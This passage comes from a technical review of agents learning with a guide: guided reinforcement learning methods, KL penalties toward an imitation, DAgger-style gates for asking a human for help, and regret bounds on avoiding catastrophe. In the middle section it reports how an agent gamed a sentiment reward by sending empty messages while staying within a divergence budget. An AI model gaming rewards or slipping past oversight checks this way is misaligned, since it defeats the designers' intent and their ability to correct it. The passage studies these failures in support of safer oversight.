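| EDGE | 9,409 | 751.2 | 5,416 | 242.7 |

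On the aircraft task, learning failed without a guide, but even a mediocre guide made near-perfect flight possible (the maximum score is 10,000). On the four-tank task, the guide already performed about as well as any policy the learners found, and most ways of using it slightly reduced the return. Residual learning was the worst guided method on the aircraft task and the best on the four-tank task.

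Berthelot and colleagues write that no method beat the guide on the tank and furnace tasks, and they advise deploying such a guide directly. Their figures contradict the first claim for the furnace, where every learner scored about 25% more than the guide. On that task, adding a guide to ordinary reinforcement learning improved scores by almost nothing.

### How the methods fail

The researchers identify three failure modes. The first, a "critic blind spot", affects IBRL. Suppose the critic scores the guide's braking at 10 and the student's proposed turn at 9, although the turn's true value is 12. IBRL always brakes, so the agent gets no new evidence about turning in that state. Meanwhile, the student keeps adjusting its policy to raise the critic's untested score.

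Hu and colleagues had already warned that this could leave their method stuck, and proposed choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. At one setting of that rule, the turn would go ahead 27% of the time. On the aircraft task, a variant of EDGE that always took the higher-scoring action reached 2,293 after 300,000 steps, while one that chose at random reached 6,109. But full IBRL reached 9,536 after a million steps, so the problem there was mostly slower learning.

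The evidence that the blind spot makes IBRL worse than using no guide is weak. IBRL's shortfall on the tanks was under 2%, with a p-value of 0.031 in a one-sided test, and the same test showed no shortfall on the furnace. Both versions of Jump-Start also did worse than the unguided learner on the tanks, although neither uses the critic's score to choose actions. The blind spot therefore cannot explain why guides in general failed to help on that task.

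The second failure mode, "residual saturation", comes from the limit on the learned correction. Suppose steering ranges from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), and the guide steers at −0.6 when the correct action is +0.4. If the correction cannot exceed 0.5, the agent can get no closer than −0.1, however long it trains. The aircraft's guide made persistent errors of this kind because its fixed settings could not follow a heading that kept turning. The tank guide needed only small corrections, and residual learning matched the guide's performance from the first evaluation.

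Saturation does not fully explain the aircraft result. With a correction of zero, residual learning would have matched the guide's score of 4,766, but it scored 3,211. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because the guide's score varied so much between runs.

The third, "buffer poisoning", affects the version of Jump-Start that uses the guide only at the start. The agent stores the guide's experience and goes on learning from it after the guide has gone. If the guide is badly tuned, the student starts from misleading data and gets no further help. With a badly tuned aircraft guide, this method scored −6,590. EDGE, which can still call on the guide later, scored −4,745. The difference is statistically clear, but both students failed badly. (These runs lasted only 300,000 steps.)

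Berthelot and colleagues also added errors to the guide's actions or the agent's observations after training. On the aircraft task, only residual learning still had a positive return. It had the lowest score under normal conditions but was the least fragile, which matters more than peak return when the priority is to avoid a crash.

They turn these results into rules for choosing a method, based partly on guide quality, which they define as the guide's return divided by the learner's return without the guide. However, the qualities they report (98%, 80%, 50% and 36%) match the scores only if the guide's return is divided by the best method's return, which nobody knows before training. Dividing by the unguided return, as the definition requires, gives a negative quality for the aircraft guide.

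The comparison measures return but not harm during training. Each score averages only the last 200,000 steps, so a method could crash the aircraft constantly before then and still rank first. Before the scored runs, the researchers also searched for good settings using 30 trials per method and task, each with 20 runs of up to a million steps. This search took up to 600 million steps of trial and error per method and task, which is possible only in simulation.

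### Learning when to withdraw the guide

A schedule that withdraws the guide has to anticipate how quickly the student will learn. In October 2026, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning the guide's share of control from the reward. They divide each episode into blocks, usually of 100 steps, and draw at random who acts in each one. The guide gets a block with probability $\rho$, which changes roughly as follows:

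$$\rho\leftarrow\rho+\eta\,\bigl(\bar A_{\text{guide}}-\bar A_{\text{student}}-c\,\sigma\bigr)$$

$\bar A$ measures how much better a block turned out than the critic expected from its starting state, averaged over the guide's or the student's blocks. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of this measure, $\eta$ is a step size and $c$ sets the penalty for using the guide. Without that penalty, a guide that was no better than the student could keep its share forever, and $\rho$ stayed above zero on 13 of 25 control tasks. The student also imitates the guide during the guide's blocks.

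One guide was a controller that balanced a pole on a cart by planning with an internal model. The researchers varied its quality by introducing errors of up to 90% in the model's masses. The guide's share reached zero after 9.8 million steps with an exact model and after 2.2 million with the worst one. Even with the worst model, the student ended up better than one trained without a guide.

In a harder test, the guide never succeeded. A sliding object had to cross a frozen lake full of holes, and the guide planned the shortest path without allowing for the slippery ice. The student learned to follow the guide's general route while keeping away from the holes, and reached the goal in 98.5% of tests. The success rate was 28% with Jump-Start and zero when the student cloned the guide before reward training.

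The method did not always work so well with weak guides. In a grid world with lava, where the guide earned 15% of the attainable return, the student scored 0.42. With a fixed withdrawal schedule, the student scored 0.64, although no single schedule worked well across all the tasks.

Falling into a hole in the lake ended the episode with no penalty beyond the lost chance of reaching the goal, and the researchers do not report how often the student fell while learning. The random draw also ignores danger, so if a robot near real stairs made five decisions per second, an untrained student could control it for 20 seconds at a time. The rule withdraws guides that earn little reward, so a safe but slow guide will lose control early if the reward doesn't fully count harm.

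### Staying close to an imitation

Another approach is to let the student improve on its guide but penalise it for straying too far. The same penalty was suggested earlier to keep reward training from undoing a cloned policy's caution, and SaGui's distillation uses a similar term. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the penalty can fail when the guide is only an imitation of the policy one trusts.

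The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent's policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\beta$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_1,\ldots,a_T)}{\beta(a_1,\ldots,a_T)}\right]$$

where the probabilities are those each policy gives to the whole sequence of actions, given what it observes. The agent pays heavily for actions that $\beta$ considers unlikely, and infinitely for actions that $\beta$ rules out.

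Training an imitation $\beta$ of a trusted policy $\tau$ makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\beta)$ small, so $\beta$ gives reasonable probability to whatever $\tau$ does. But $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\beta)$ can be small even if $\beta$ also gives some probability to actions $\tau$ would never take. Limiting $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ then allows the agent's policy $\pi$ to take those actions, even though doing so makes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ infinite.

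The full argument has four premises:

1. The reward is flawed, and policies that come close to maximising it behave in ways the designers would not accept.
2. In a new situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out actions that the trusted policy would never take, because it has no evidence about them.
3. A reward-seeking agent can find those actions and make them much more likely.
4. Near-optimal behaviour has a short description, and an imitator that favours simple explanations gives simple behaviour relatively high probability.

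Suppose the operator would never drive the delivery robot at full speed. When a fire alarm sounds for the first time, the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to "full speed from now on". An agent that adopts this behaviour incurs a one-time penalty of $\log 1{,}000\approx 6.9$. The imitator predicts each action from the run so far, so after a few seconds at full speed it assigns a high probability to staying at full speed, and continuing adds almost no further penalty.

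Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data. Once some event happens for the first time, there is a near-optimal policy whose total divergence from the imitator stays below a limit. This limit depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, and does not grow with the length of the run. More demonstrations help only because simple events in them are no longer new, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly. No one can build this ideal imitator, so the theorem does not directly cover an ordinary cloned policy.

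The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in a real system. They used Mixtral, a language model, as the imitation and trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, which Mixtral also wrote. The agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agent learned to send empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies, which the sentiment program scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them. A language-model judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of the budget-10 agents 85% of the time.

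A budget of 10 lets an agent adopt behaviour that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues think a teacher would stay this silent in fewer than 1 in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the model. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. The experiment supports the second and third premises and shows an imitator continuing a simple pattern. It does not test whether near-optimal policies are simple in general, and the silence was harmless.

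Their proposed remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps every sufficiently plausible explanation of the demonstrations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two explanations of the operator remain:

| Action near the stairs | Explanation A | Explanation B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Turn | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drive forward | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

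The probabilities in the last column add up to 0.7, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If one of the explanations is correct, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the operator does, so an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the operator. Nobody has tested this remedy, because the imitator takes too much computation and finding a good approximation is still an open problem.

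### Does the argument apply to other guides?

The central step of the argument requires a difference between a trusted policy and a model of it. There is no such difference when the student directly queries a hand-written controller, or when it uses SaGui's guide, which learned under a safety constraint rather than from demonstrations. If such a guide gives an action zero probability, a finite KL limit prevents the student from taking that action. IBRL often uses a cloned guide, but it doesn't limit how far the student can move from it, so the theorem doesn't apply and the student lacks even the imperfect protection of a KL limit.

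A directly queried guide can still fail to protect the student if it gives dangerous actions a small probability instead of zero. SaGui's guide gets a bonus for varied behaviour, which encourages such probabilities. Suppose a guide causes a catastrophe with probability $p$ per episode and the student may diverge from it by at most $b$. The student's probability of catastrophe, $q$, then has to satisfy

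$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le b$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $b=1$, $q$ can be as high as 9.5%. A student would approach this limit only if the catastrophe, or something that leads to it, earned reward.

Other measures of distance can be worse. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any outcome under two policies. With a limit of 0.01, a student can take a forbidden, high-reward course of action in 1% of episodes even if its guide is perfect and never does.

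A conventional controller returns a single action with no probabilities, which makes the KL divergence infinite for any student that departs from it. Engineers can instead limit the numerical difference between the student's action and the controller's, as residual learning does. A safe limit has to depend on the state, because a small change in steering may be harmless in an open corridor but send the robot over the edge at the top of the stairs.

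## How does an agent decide when to query its guide?

If the guide is a program, a gate can query it at every step, as EGPO's does. Querying a person that often would take too much of their time, so the agent has to decide whether to query before it knows what the guide would do. Researchers call a method "robot-gated" if the agent decides when to ask, and "human-gated" if the person decides when to take over. Most of the signals that gates use originated in four variants of DAgger from 2016 to 2021.

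### Predicted disagreement

For SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict whether the student's steering would differ too much from the guide's. The guide takes over when the network expects that

$$(a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{guide}})^2>0.0025$$

Steering runs from −1 to +1, and the guide should take over when its steering would differ from the student's by more than 0.05, a squared difference of 0.0025. When the student steers at 0.10, for example, it should keep control if the guide would steer at 0.13, but not if the guide would steer at 0.18. The network that makes this decision learns from states where both actions are known, but in use it receives only the student's processed camera image.

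In a racing simulator, a cloned student with this gate drove without fault. The guide, a rule-based controller, drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of training on the states where the gate had switched to the guide, the student drove just as well without the guide.

### Doubt among several models

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several networks on the same data and uses the variance of their output actions to measure uncertainty. Suppose five networks steer the delivery robot. In a familiar corridor they output 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, a variance of 0.0002. In front of an unfamiliar pillar, two output −0.4, one outputs 0 and two output 0.4, a variance of 0.128. With a threshold of 0.02, the student drives in the corridor and the guide takes over at the pillar.

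The full method also applies a disagreement test, which requires the student's average action to be close to the guide's. This method needs the guide's action at every step, either to compare it or to carry it out, so only the doubt test used alone can save queries. On a simulated pendulum, the disagreement test let the student act in scattered, often dangerous states where it matched the guide by chance. The doubt test kept the student close to states in its training data.

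### The human's own judgement

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) leaves the decision to a person, who watches the student drive, takes the wheel when the situation looks unsafe, and keeps it until the danger has passed. The student learns from the person's actions during these takeovers. Kelly and colleagues argue that people give poor corrections when the car doesn't respond to their steering, or responds only some of the time.

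Their method also records the networks' doubt at each takeover and averages the last quarter of these values to set a threshold for later use. If there were eight takeovers and the last two came at doubts of 0.04 and 0.06, the threshold would be 0.05. In simulation, the trained policy had about one-twelfth as many collisions per metre when it started in states below the threshold as in states above it. But a person takes over only after noticing the danger and reacting, so a threshold learned this way may trigger late. Kelly and colleagues advise against the method where people cannot react quickly to danger.

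### Novelty combined with risk

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, keep the variance test as a measure of novelty and add an estimate of risk:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=1-Q_G(s,a)$$

$Q_G(s,a)$ is the discounted probability that the student reaches its goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and risk is $1-Q_G(s,a)$. The gate queries the guide if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. Suppose the robot often drives through a narrow doorway, so its networks agree and their variance, which measures novelty, is low. But it reaches its goal only 60% of the time, taking ten steps when it does. With a discount factor of 0.99, $Q_G$ is $0.6\times0.99^{10}\approx0.54$ and the risk is 0.46. With a risk threshold of 0.4, the gate would query the guide, though the novelty test alone would not.

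This measures failure at the task rather than harm, so a robot stuck in a corner has failed just as much as one that has fallen downstairs. The discount also makes distant goals look risky. A robot that is certain to succeed after 70 steps has a risk of 0.51.

Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. The last two columns of the table are averages over successful training episodes.

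| Method | Success without help | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 3.9 | 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 57% | 1.5 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 0.9 | 44 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49% | 1.0 | 8 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49% | 0.8 | 35 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person least often among the complete methods, but each interruption lasted longer, and the student received twice as many corrections as with HG-DAgger. The extra data may explain part of ThriftyDAgger's lead, but probably not all of it, because the version without the novelty test received nearly as many corrections and did worse than HG-DAgger.

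### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more dangers but causes more needless queries. Suppose the delivery robot makes a million decisions, of which 100 are dangerous. With a high threshold, the gate queries the operator in 80 of the dangerous cases and 1,000 harmless ones. With a low threshold, it queries in 99 dangerous cases and 50,000 harmless ones. The low threshold prevents 19 more misses but adds 49,000 needless queries, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 2,600 times as bad as a needless query. That is true if the robot might hit a child, but not if it might only scuff a wall.

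More generally, let $p$ be the probability of harm without a query, $H$ the cost of that harm and $c$ the cost of a query. If the guide would prevent the harm, the agent should query when

$$p > \frac{c}{H}$$

If the harm would be 10,000 times as bad as a query, the agent should query its guide whenever the probability of harm exceeds one in 10,000. Nearly all queries close to that threshold will be unnecessary. For a catastrophe, the threshold may be one in a million or lower, so the agent has to estimate tiny probabilities from data that contain few or no examples of the event.

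ThriftyDAgger calculates its thresholds from a budget the user chooses. If the budget is 1% of steps, each threshold is the value that 1% of past states exceeded. In the ring task, novelty triggered queries on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%, nearly twice the nominal budget in total. This procedure controls the operator's workload but doesn't account for how much harm a missed query would cause. For example, Hoque and colleagues suggest a smaller budget at night, when fewer operators are available, although a missed query would be just as harmful then.

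### Where the signals fail

Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. If all five were trained only on dry floors and cannot detect water, they will agree on braking one metre from the stairs when the floor is wet, and the robot will slide over the edge with almost no measured uncertainty. A network trained on the same data to predict disagreement can fail in the same way.

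*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports both kinds of error in a driving simulator. The variance test gave no warning when the car in front suddenly turned right, although the human expert thought an intervention was necessary. The test also triggered a request for help on a curve that a more proficient student could handle.

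Familiar places can also be dangerous. Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves a utensil close to a person's mouth. Even if it has done so many times, a small error can hurt the person, while a much larger error in open space would do no harm. A single limit on disagreement between the networks is therefore too loose near the person and too strict in open space. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method equates familiarity with safety, and that this fails where the expert must often pass close to danger. A risk estimate can help, but a robot that has never fallen may have no basis for predicting a fall. The networks may also disagree about a new carpet that the robot could cross safely.

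Cai and colleagues instead train the gate to imitate the human's decisions to intervene. It learns to score student actions +1 if they differ from the human's by more than a tolerance, and the human's own actions −1. Training also carries these scores back to earlier steps, so the student can ask for help before it makes a mistake. As the student improves, its scores fall and it asks less often. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the burden of human takeovers and in learning efficiency. However, the labels depend on the size of the disagreement, so a small but dangerous difference can stay within the tolerance.

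### When a late handover makes things worse

The gate must query early enough to allow for the handover as well as the stopping distance. The unloaded delivery robot needs 0.75 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. If the operator takes one second to gain control, the robot travels 1.5 metres before it starts to brake, so the gate must query at least 2.25 metres from the stairs.

A later query can turn a safe stop into a fall. Suppose the student is about to brake 1.2 metres from the stairs, which would leave 0.45 metres to spare. If the gate hands control to the operator at that moment, the robot coasts at full speed for half a second, covering 0.75 metres before the operator brakes. Braking takes another 0.75 metres, so the robot goes over the edge. Automatic braking during the handover would prevent this fall, but stopping is unsafe in some places, such as on a motorway.

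Repeated switching can also cause trouble. Kelly and colleagues point out that two controllers can each be stable and still become unstable when they alternate. For example, let $p$ be a robot's position error and $h$ its heading error:

- Under the student, the next errors are $p'=2h$ and $h'=0$.
- Under the guide, they are $p'=0$ and $h'=2p$.

Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. But if the robot starts with $p=0$ and $h=1$ and the controllers take turns, student first, the remaining error grows from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8. People can make the problem worse, since pilots who sense they have lost some control often overcorrect.

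ThriftyDAgger reduces switching by applying a stricter risk threshold for returning control to the agent than for taking it away. To get earlier warnings, Zhang and Cho trained a version of SafeDAgger's gate to predict disagreement one second ahead, and found a similar trend in its results.

### Meeting the guide for the first time in use

These early gates learn with the guide available. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder case, in which a student masters its training tasks alone and then faces unfamiliar tasks with a guide it has never worked with. The paper's benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), has 19 environments.

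| Domain | Environments | Change between training and testing | Simulated guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (grid navigation) | 3 | Mostly larger grids | Policy trained on the test tasks |
| Procgen (video games) | 11 | Harder levels | Policy trained on the test tasks |
| CLIPort (robot arm) | 5 | New object shapes and colours | Hand-written controller |

Each step under the guide's control reduces the net reward by a fraction $\alpha$ of the guide's average reward per step. If the guide earns a total reward of 10 over 50 steps, that average is 0.2. With $\alpha=0.5$, each step the guide controls subtracts 0.1, so leaving the whole task to the guide gives a net reward of 5. The score combines results for several values of $\alpha$.

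The developer has to choose the gate's threshold without access to the guide or the test tasks. The researchers therefore simulated the setup on the training tasks, where a less-trained version of the student stood in for the student and the fully trained student acted as the guide. This method requires some knowledge of how badly the student will do on the new tasks, and the researchers excluded environments where they could not build a suitable stand-in.

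In a comparison of 23 methods and more than 2,600 gate policies, no method came first in more than three environments. Querying at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated rules in several environments. Rules based on the student's confidence in its own action clearly beat a novelty detector in ten environments.

To estimate the best achievable result, the researchers trained gates by reinforcement learning with full access to the guide and the test tasks. Simpler gates came close to this standard in three environments, but none did on the robot-arm tasks. The trained gate scored 0.83 against 0.73 on one of these tasks and led by at least 21% to 40% on the other four, depending on the task.

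Choosing thresholds with perfect knowledge of test performance helped little in most environments, while replacing the threshold rules with the trained gates brought large gains in ten environments. The rules' main weakness was therefore their simplicity, since one threshold on one score cannot express a complicated strategy. Gates given the raw observation also generally beat those given only the student's internal signals, which suggests that a student's confidence is often not enough to tell when it needs help.

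The benchmark measures reward, so a missed danger affects the score only through the reward the agent loses. The simulated guides also take over immediately, which real operators cannot do.

### Later tests on robots and language models

The early methods are now mainly of historical interest, but Cai and colleagues still used ThriftyDAgger as a baseline in 2025. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses ThriftyDAgger as its example of robot gating and HG-DAgger as an example of human gating. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) cites both as earlier work but compares its own gate with newer systems.

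Their gate learns while the student trains on a real robot arm. It estimates the value of letting the student act, of moving the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and of running a scripted routine. Using either form of help incurs a penalty. At intervals the student must act alone, for longer stretches after repeated success and shorter ones after safety failures. This gives the gate fresh evidence about the student, which IBRL can lack.

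| Method | Average success over five tasks | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL (operator decides) | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

These results are strong for choosing among automated guides, but they don't cover when to ask a person, because human takeover was a separate safety override that the gate did not control.

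Language-model agents face a similar choice between acting and referring a decision to someone else. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the cost of a wrong decision against the labour cost of a referral. It found that overconfident models acted when they should have referred the decision, underconfident models referred decisions they could have handled, and behaviour varied even within a model family. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold at which a weaker model should hand over to a stronger one, based on a running estimate of the weaker model's chance of success. How well the rule works depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and the evidence for the rule comes mainly from simulation.

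*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents tasks with known obstacles and a tool for putting questions to a simulated person. Precision is the share of questions that are relevant, and recall is the share of obstacles that the questions resolve. No model scored consistently high on both. The benchmark combines them into one score, Ask-F1:

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

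This score treats needless questions and missed obstacles as equally serious. Suppose a task has five obstacles. One agent asks ten questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four obstacles, for a score of 0.53. Another asks two questions, both relevant, and resolves two obstacles, for a higher score of 0.57, even though it leaves three obstacles unresolved and the first agent leaves only one.

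## Can an agent that queries less and less still be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe?

Tests of query rules show how often an agent succeeded, but they can't rule out a rare catastrophe. A guarantee needs a mathematical model of what the agent knows and how it can fail. In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the agent receives an input $x_t$ at each of $T$ steps, such as the delivery robot's position and speed. It then either chooses an action itself or queries the guide and takes the guide's action. Let $\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$ be the probability that action $a_t$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of these probabilities. The agent's regret is the amount by which its product falls short of the guide's:

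$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\bigl(x_t,\pi_g(x_t)\bigr)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$$

Here $\pi_g$ is the guide's policy. If the guide is perfectly safe and the agent takes a one-in-1,000 risk on each of 100 steps, the agent's product is $0.999^{100}\approx0.905$ and its regret is about 0.095.

The agent never observes these probabilities. A robot that crosses the landing without falling doesn't find out whether the risk was zero or one in ten, so it can learn only from the guide's answers. The guarantee is also relative to the guide, so if the guide has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent with no regret has the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no almost perfectly safe guide exists for it.

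### Why a shrinking average is not enough

Learning theory usually requires only that regret, averaged over the steps, go to zero. That is too weak here because catastrophe can become almost certain even while the average risk shrinks, as in the earlier example where the risk at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the *total* expected regret to go to zero as $T$ grows, while queries become a vanishing share of the steps. If the guide is perfectly safe, total regret can't fall during a run, because later success doesn't cancel an earlier risk. Longer runs must instead have lower total regret, so an agent with a longer run has to be more careful from the start.

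### A problem with too many independent answers

To query less over time, the agent must be able to apply an answer to inputs it hasn't asked about. The model assumes "local generalization", meaning that for some number $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi_g(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi_g(x'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If the guide drives forward when it is 2 metres from the stairs, driving forward at 1.99 metres must be almost as safe as whatever the guide would do there. Without such an assumption, any departure from the guide's action could be fatal, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent can't avoid all departures.

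Their main negative result holds even with this assumption. If the share of steps on which an algorithm queries tends to 0, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1, meaning that in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the guide would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the algorithm knows all of them in advance.

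The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections and offers two actions. In each section, a coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe. The other action carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to $L/(2f)$ in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the perfectly safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives the agent no information about the others, so it can only guess in sections where it hasn't queried.

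The argument works only if the number of sections is between the number of queries and the number of steps. If there are fewer sections than queries, the agent can ask about all of them. With as many sections as steps, each mistake carries so little risk that an agent could be wrong every time and still have a fair chance of survival. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use $f=\sqrt{QT}$ sections, where $Q$ is the number of queries and $T$ is the number of steps.

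With a million steps and 10,000 queries, this gives 100,000 sections, at least 90,000 of which never receive a query. About 900,000 inputs fall in those sections, and the agent is wrong on about half of them. With $L=1$, each wrong action carries an average risk of $1/(4f)$, or one in 400,000. These risks add up to about 1.1, so the chance of survival is roughly $e^{-1.1}$, or one in three. With a trillion steps and 100 million queries, the chance of survival is about one in 240,000.

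This construction uses a harder problem for longer runs, with more sections and therefore more facts to learn. On a real staircase, the number of rules doesn't grow with the time the robot works there. If the number of sections stayed at 100, one query in each would reveal the whole policy.

### What makes the problem solvable

The positive theorem requires the algorithm to know a class of policies that contains the guide's. That class must be learnable in the ordinary sense, which rules out arbitrarily complicated policies. One common measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. The class "brake when closer to the stairs than some fixed distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it brakes at the farther of two positions and drives on at the nearer one. In the impossible problem,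 the sections can have any combination of answers, so the VC dimension grows with the length of the run.

A finite VC dimension is enough if no small region receives nearly all the inputs. If an adversary can choose the inputs, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the adversary can force. Simple distance thresholds do not meet this stricter requirement.

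The algorithm has two parts:

1. *Learning the guide's policy.* The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy on a finite list that approximates the class. It queries the guide at random moments and reduces the weight of every policy that gave the wrong answer. At other moments it draws a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and considers that policy's action.
2. *Checking for unfamiliar inputs.* Before taking the action, the algorithm looks for a similar input where the guide's answer was the same action. If the nearest one is too far away, it queries the guide instead.

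The learning part limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Suppose the input has one dimension, $T$ is 1,000,000 and $L$ is 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm queries at random on 10% of steps and treats inputs as similar if they are within 0.0001 of each other. It makes about 100 mistakes, each of which adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so its total regret is at most about 0.01. It makes about 100,000 random queries, and the distance check adds about 10,000 more.

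For inputs with $n$ dimensions, the two bounds are of order

$$\text{queries: } T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\qquad\qquad \text{regret: } T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}$$

With ten dimensions and a million steps, the first expression gives about 720,000 queries and the second a regret factor of 0.52. The agent asks for help on most steps, and the theorem still allows it to be far less safe than its guide. The algorithm treats inputs as similar if they are within 0.27 of each other, because covering a ten-dimensional space more finely would take too many queries. Reducing the regret factor to 0.01 would require a run of $10^{42}$ steps.

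### What the numbers mean for a real robot

Even the one-dimensional case requires many queries. At five decisions per second, a million steps take about 56 hours, so 100,000 queries would mean an average of one every two seconds. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee would be useless for a robot that compared raw images.

These are worst-case upper bounds, and an agent may need far fewer queries on an ordinary task. A good representation would also reduce the number of queries. Images of a corridor contain many numbers, but the risk may depend mainly on the distance to the stairs, the speed and the load. The algorithm can work without being given that representation explicitly, but it needs accurate distances between inputs as measured in it, which practical novelty detectors can't reliably provide.

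Computation is another obstacle. The algorithm has to keep a weight for each candidate policy, and in the one-dimensional example the proof allows up to $410{,}000^d$ of them for a class with VC dimension $d$. That is manageable for $d=1$, but for $d=10$ it is about $10^{56}$.

### Earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may never complete its task, such as delivering a parcel. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, extends the result to Markov decision processes in which some mistakes are permanent, nobody resets the agent and the number of states may be infinite. It defines regret as the guide's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that chose Hell keeps accumulating regret as long as it stays there.

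The proof starts with any standard learner that receives the right answer at every step, and converts it into one that receives answers only at randomly chosen steps. Adding the distance check gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues then show that this algorithm, unchanged, earns nearly as much reward as the guide.

The last step works because the algorithm avoids catastrophe without observing $\mu_t$, so its guarantee holds for every $\mu_t$ that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore let $\mu_t$ represent the chances of moving to particular states. It follows that the agent visits nearly the same states as the guide would and takes nearly equivalent actions in them. A robot can avoid the stairs by standing still, but that would lead to different states, so an algorithm with this guarantee can't do it unless the guide does.

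If the regret for catastrophe is at most $R$, the shortfall in reward is at most $(T+1)R$ for rewards between 0 and 1. Both the number of queries and the shortfall are then of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table gives the results for a million steps, again omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Aim | Dimensions | Queries | Shortfall compared with the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid catastrophe only | 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 in the chance of survival |
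| Avoid catastrophe only | 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 in the chance of survival |
| Earn reward | 1 | 32,000 | 3% of the maximum reward |
| Earn reward | 10 | 534,000 | 53% of the maximum reward |

The newer algorithm makes fewer queries, but its regret for catastrophe in one dimension is about 0.03, three times that of the older algorithm.

Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because computing the list of policies takes a lot of computation and the query bound hardly improves on constant supervision when there are many dimensions. They suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries. The condition on spread-out inputs is also harder to meet here, because the spread has to come from the environment's own randomness, and a machine that responds almost exactly as commanded may not provide enough.

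### Delegating until every plausible hypothesis agrees

In an older line of work, the agent uses Bayesian inference to decide when to query. It starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. This approach needs no measure of distance, but the true hypothesis must be on the list.

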